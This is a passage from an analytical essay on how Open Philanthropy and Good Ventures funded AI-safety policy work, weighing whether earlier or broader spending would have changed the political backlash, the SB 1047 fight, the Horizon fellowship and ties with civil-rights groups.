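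The funders' own politics were a bigger problem. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some unspecified kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that Open Philanthropy often recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that it lacked good proposals, not money. A critic answered that those donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, and that people would not found conservative groups if they knew the largest funder was closed to them. Muehlhauser said his team had consistently found money for such work.

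The early caution may have done some good. If Moskovitz and Tuna, major donors to the Democrats, had paid for a large campaign to regulate AI during Trump's first term, Republicans would have had an obvious reason to distrust it. Quiet grants to CSET and the Wilson Center gave them less to object to.

### Whether earlier spending would have brought the backlash sooner

The funders' defenders can argue that a larger, earlier effort would have provoked the backlash sooner, when the field was too small to answer it. Critics can argue that the backlash came despite the caution, and that an older field with more kinds of supporters would have coped with it better.

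The timing of the hostile coverage supports critics of the caution. The first CSET grant, which Open Philanthropy explained in public, drew little of it until 2023. Reporters took an interest when AI became important and Congress began to act. More grants for fellowships and research in 2018 would probably have added material to the Politico article, but they would not have brought it forward to 2019.

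Berger thought some of the opposition was easy to explain, because the money and national power at stake in AI were growing while AI had caused no large public harm. Neither cause depended on how much philanthropists had spent. Opposition also grew in other countries, and in 2025 France renamed the next international AI Safety Summit the AI Action Summit and gave safety only a minor place.

The defenders' argument for caution is much stronger for lobbying than for training and research. Opponents organised against SB 1047 because it was a real bill that would have cost them money. A serious bill in 2019 might have provoked similar opposition on a smaller scale, though it might also have passed more easily because the companies had less at stake. But it would have been written before anyone understood language models, and its supporters might have found themselves defending a bad law in 2023.

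It is less certain that more funders would have protected the field. Politico's case depended heavily on one couple's money and their ties to two companies, and donors with no such ties would have weakened that case. By 2024, funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed. But the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also criticised other funders, making a similar complaint about gifts from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Tarbell Center, which places journalists in newsrooms. Those two funders belong to much the same circle as Open Philanthropy, so adding them did not make the field look broader to outsiders.

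Horizon came through the attack well. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists a grant of $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and two gifts totalling $10.9 million through other charities in 2024. Those charities manage accounts for donors whom the filings do not name, so it is unclear whether the money came from new people. Horizon had a few years' record and friends in many offices, and its survival is some evidence that age helps a programme withstand a hostile article.

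Muehlhauser has credited most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included government testing institutes, chip controls and Europe's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Such work is hard for opponents to attack but depends on officials willing to act, and he described a lack of political will as the greatest remaining barrier.

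The people best placed to help with that in 2023 often disagreed with the field about the risk of extinction. That September the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about the effects of existing AI systems on civil rights. Deborah Raji, who shared their concerns, thought the network Open Philanthropy had built badly outmatched them. Both camps still had reason to want companies to report accidents and protect whistleblowers. A few joint grants for such measures before 2022 would have cost little and carried little risk of harm, and might have given the field allies with members and experience fighting companies in Congress.
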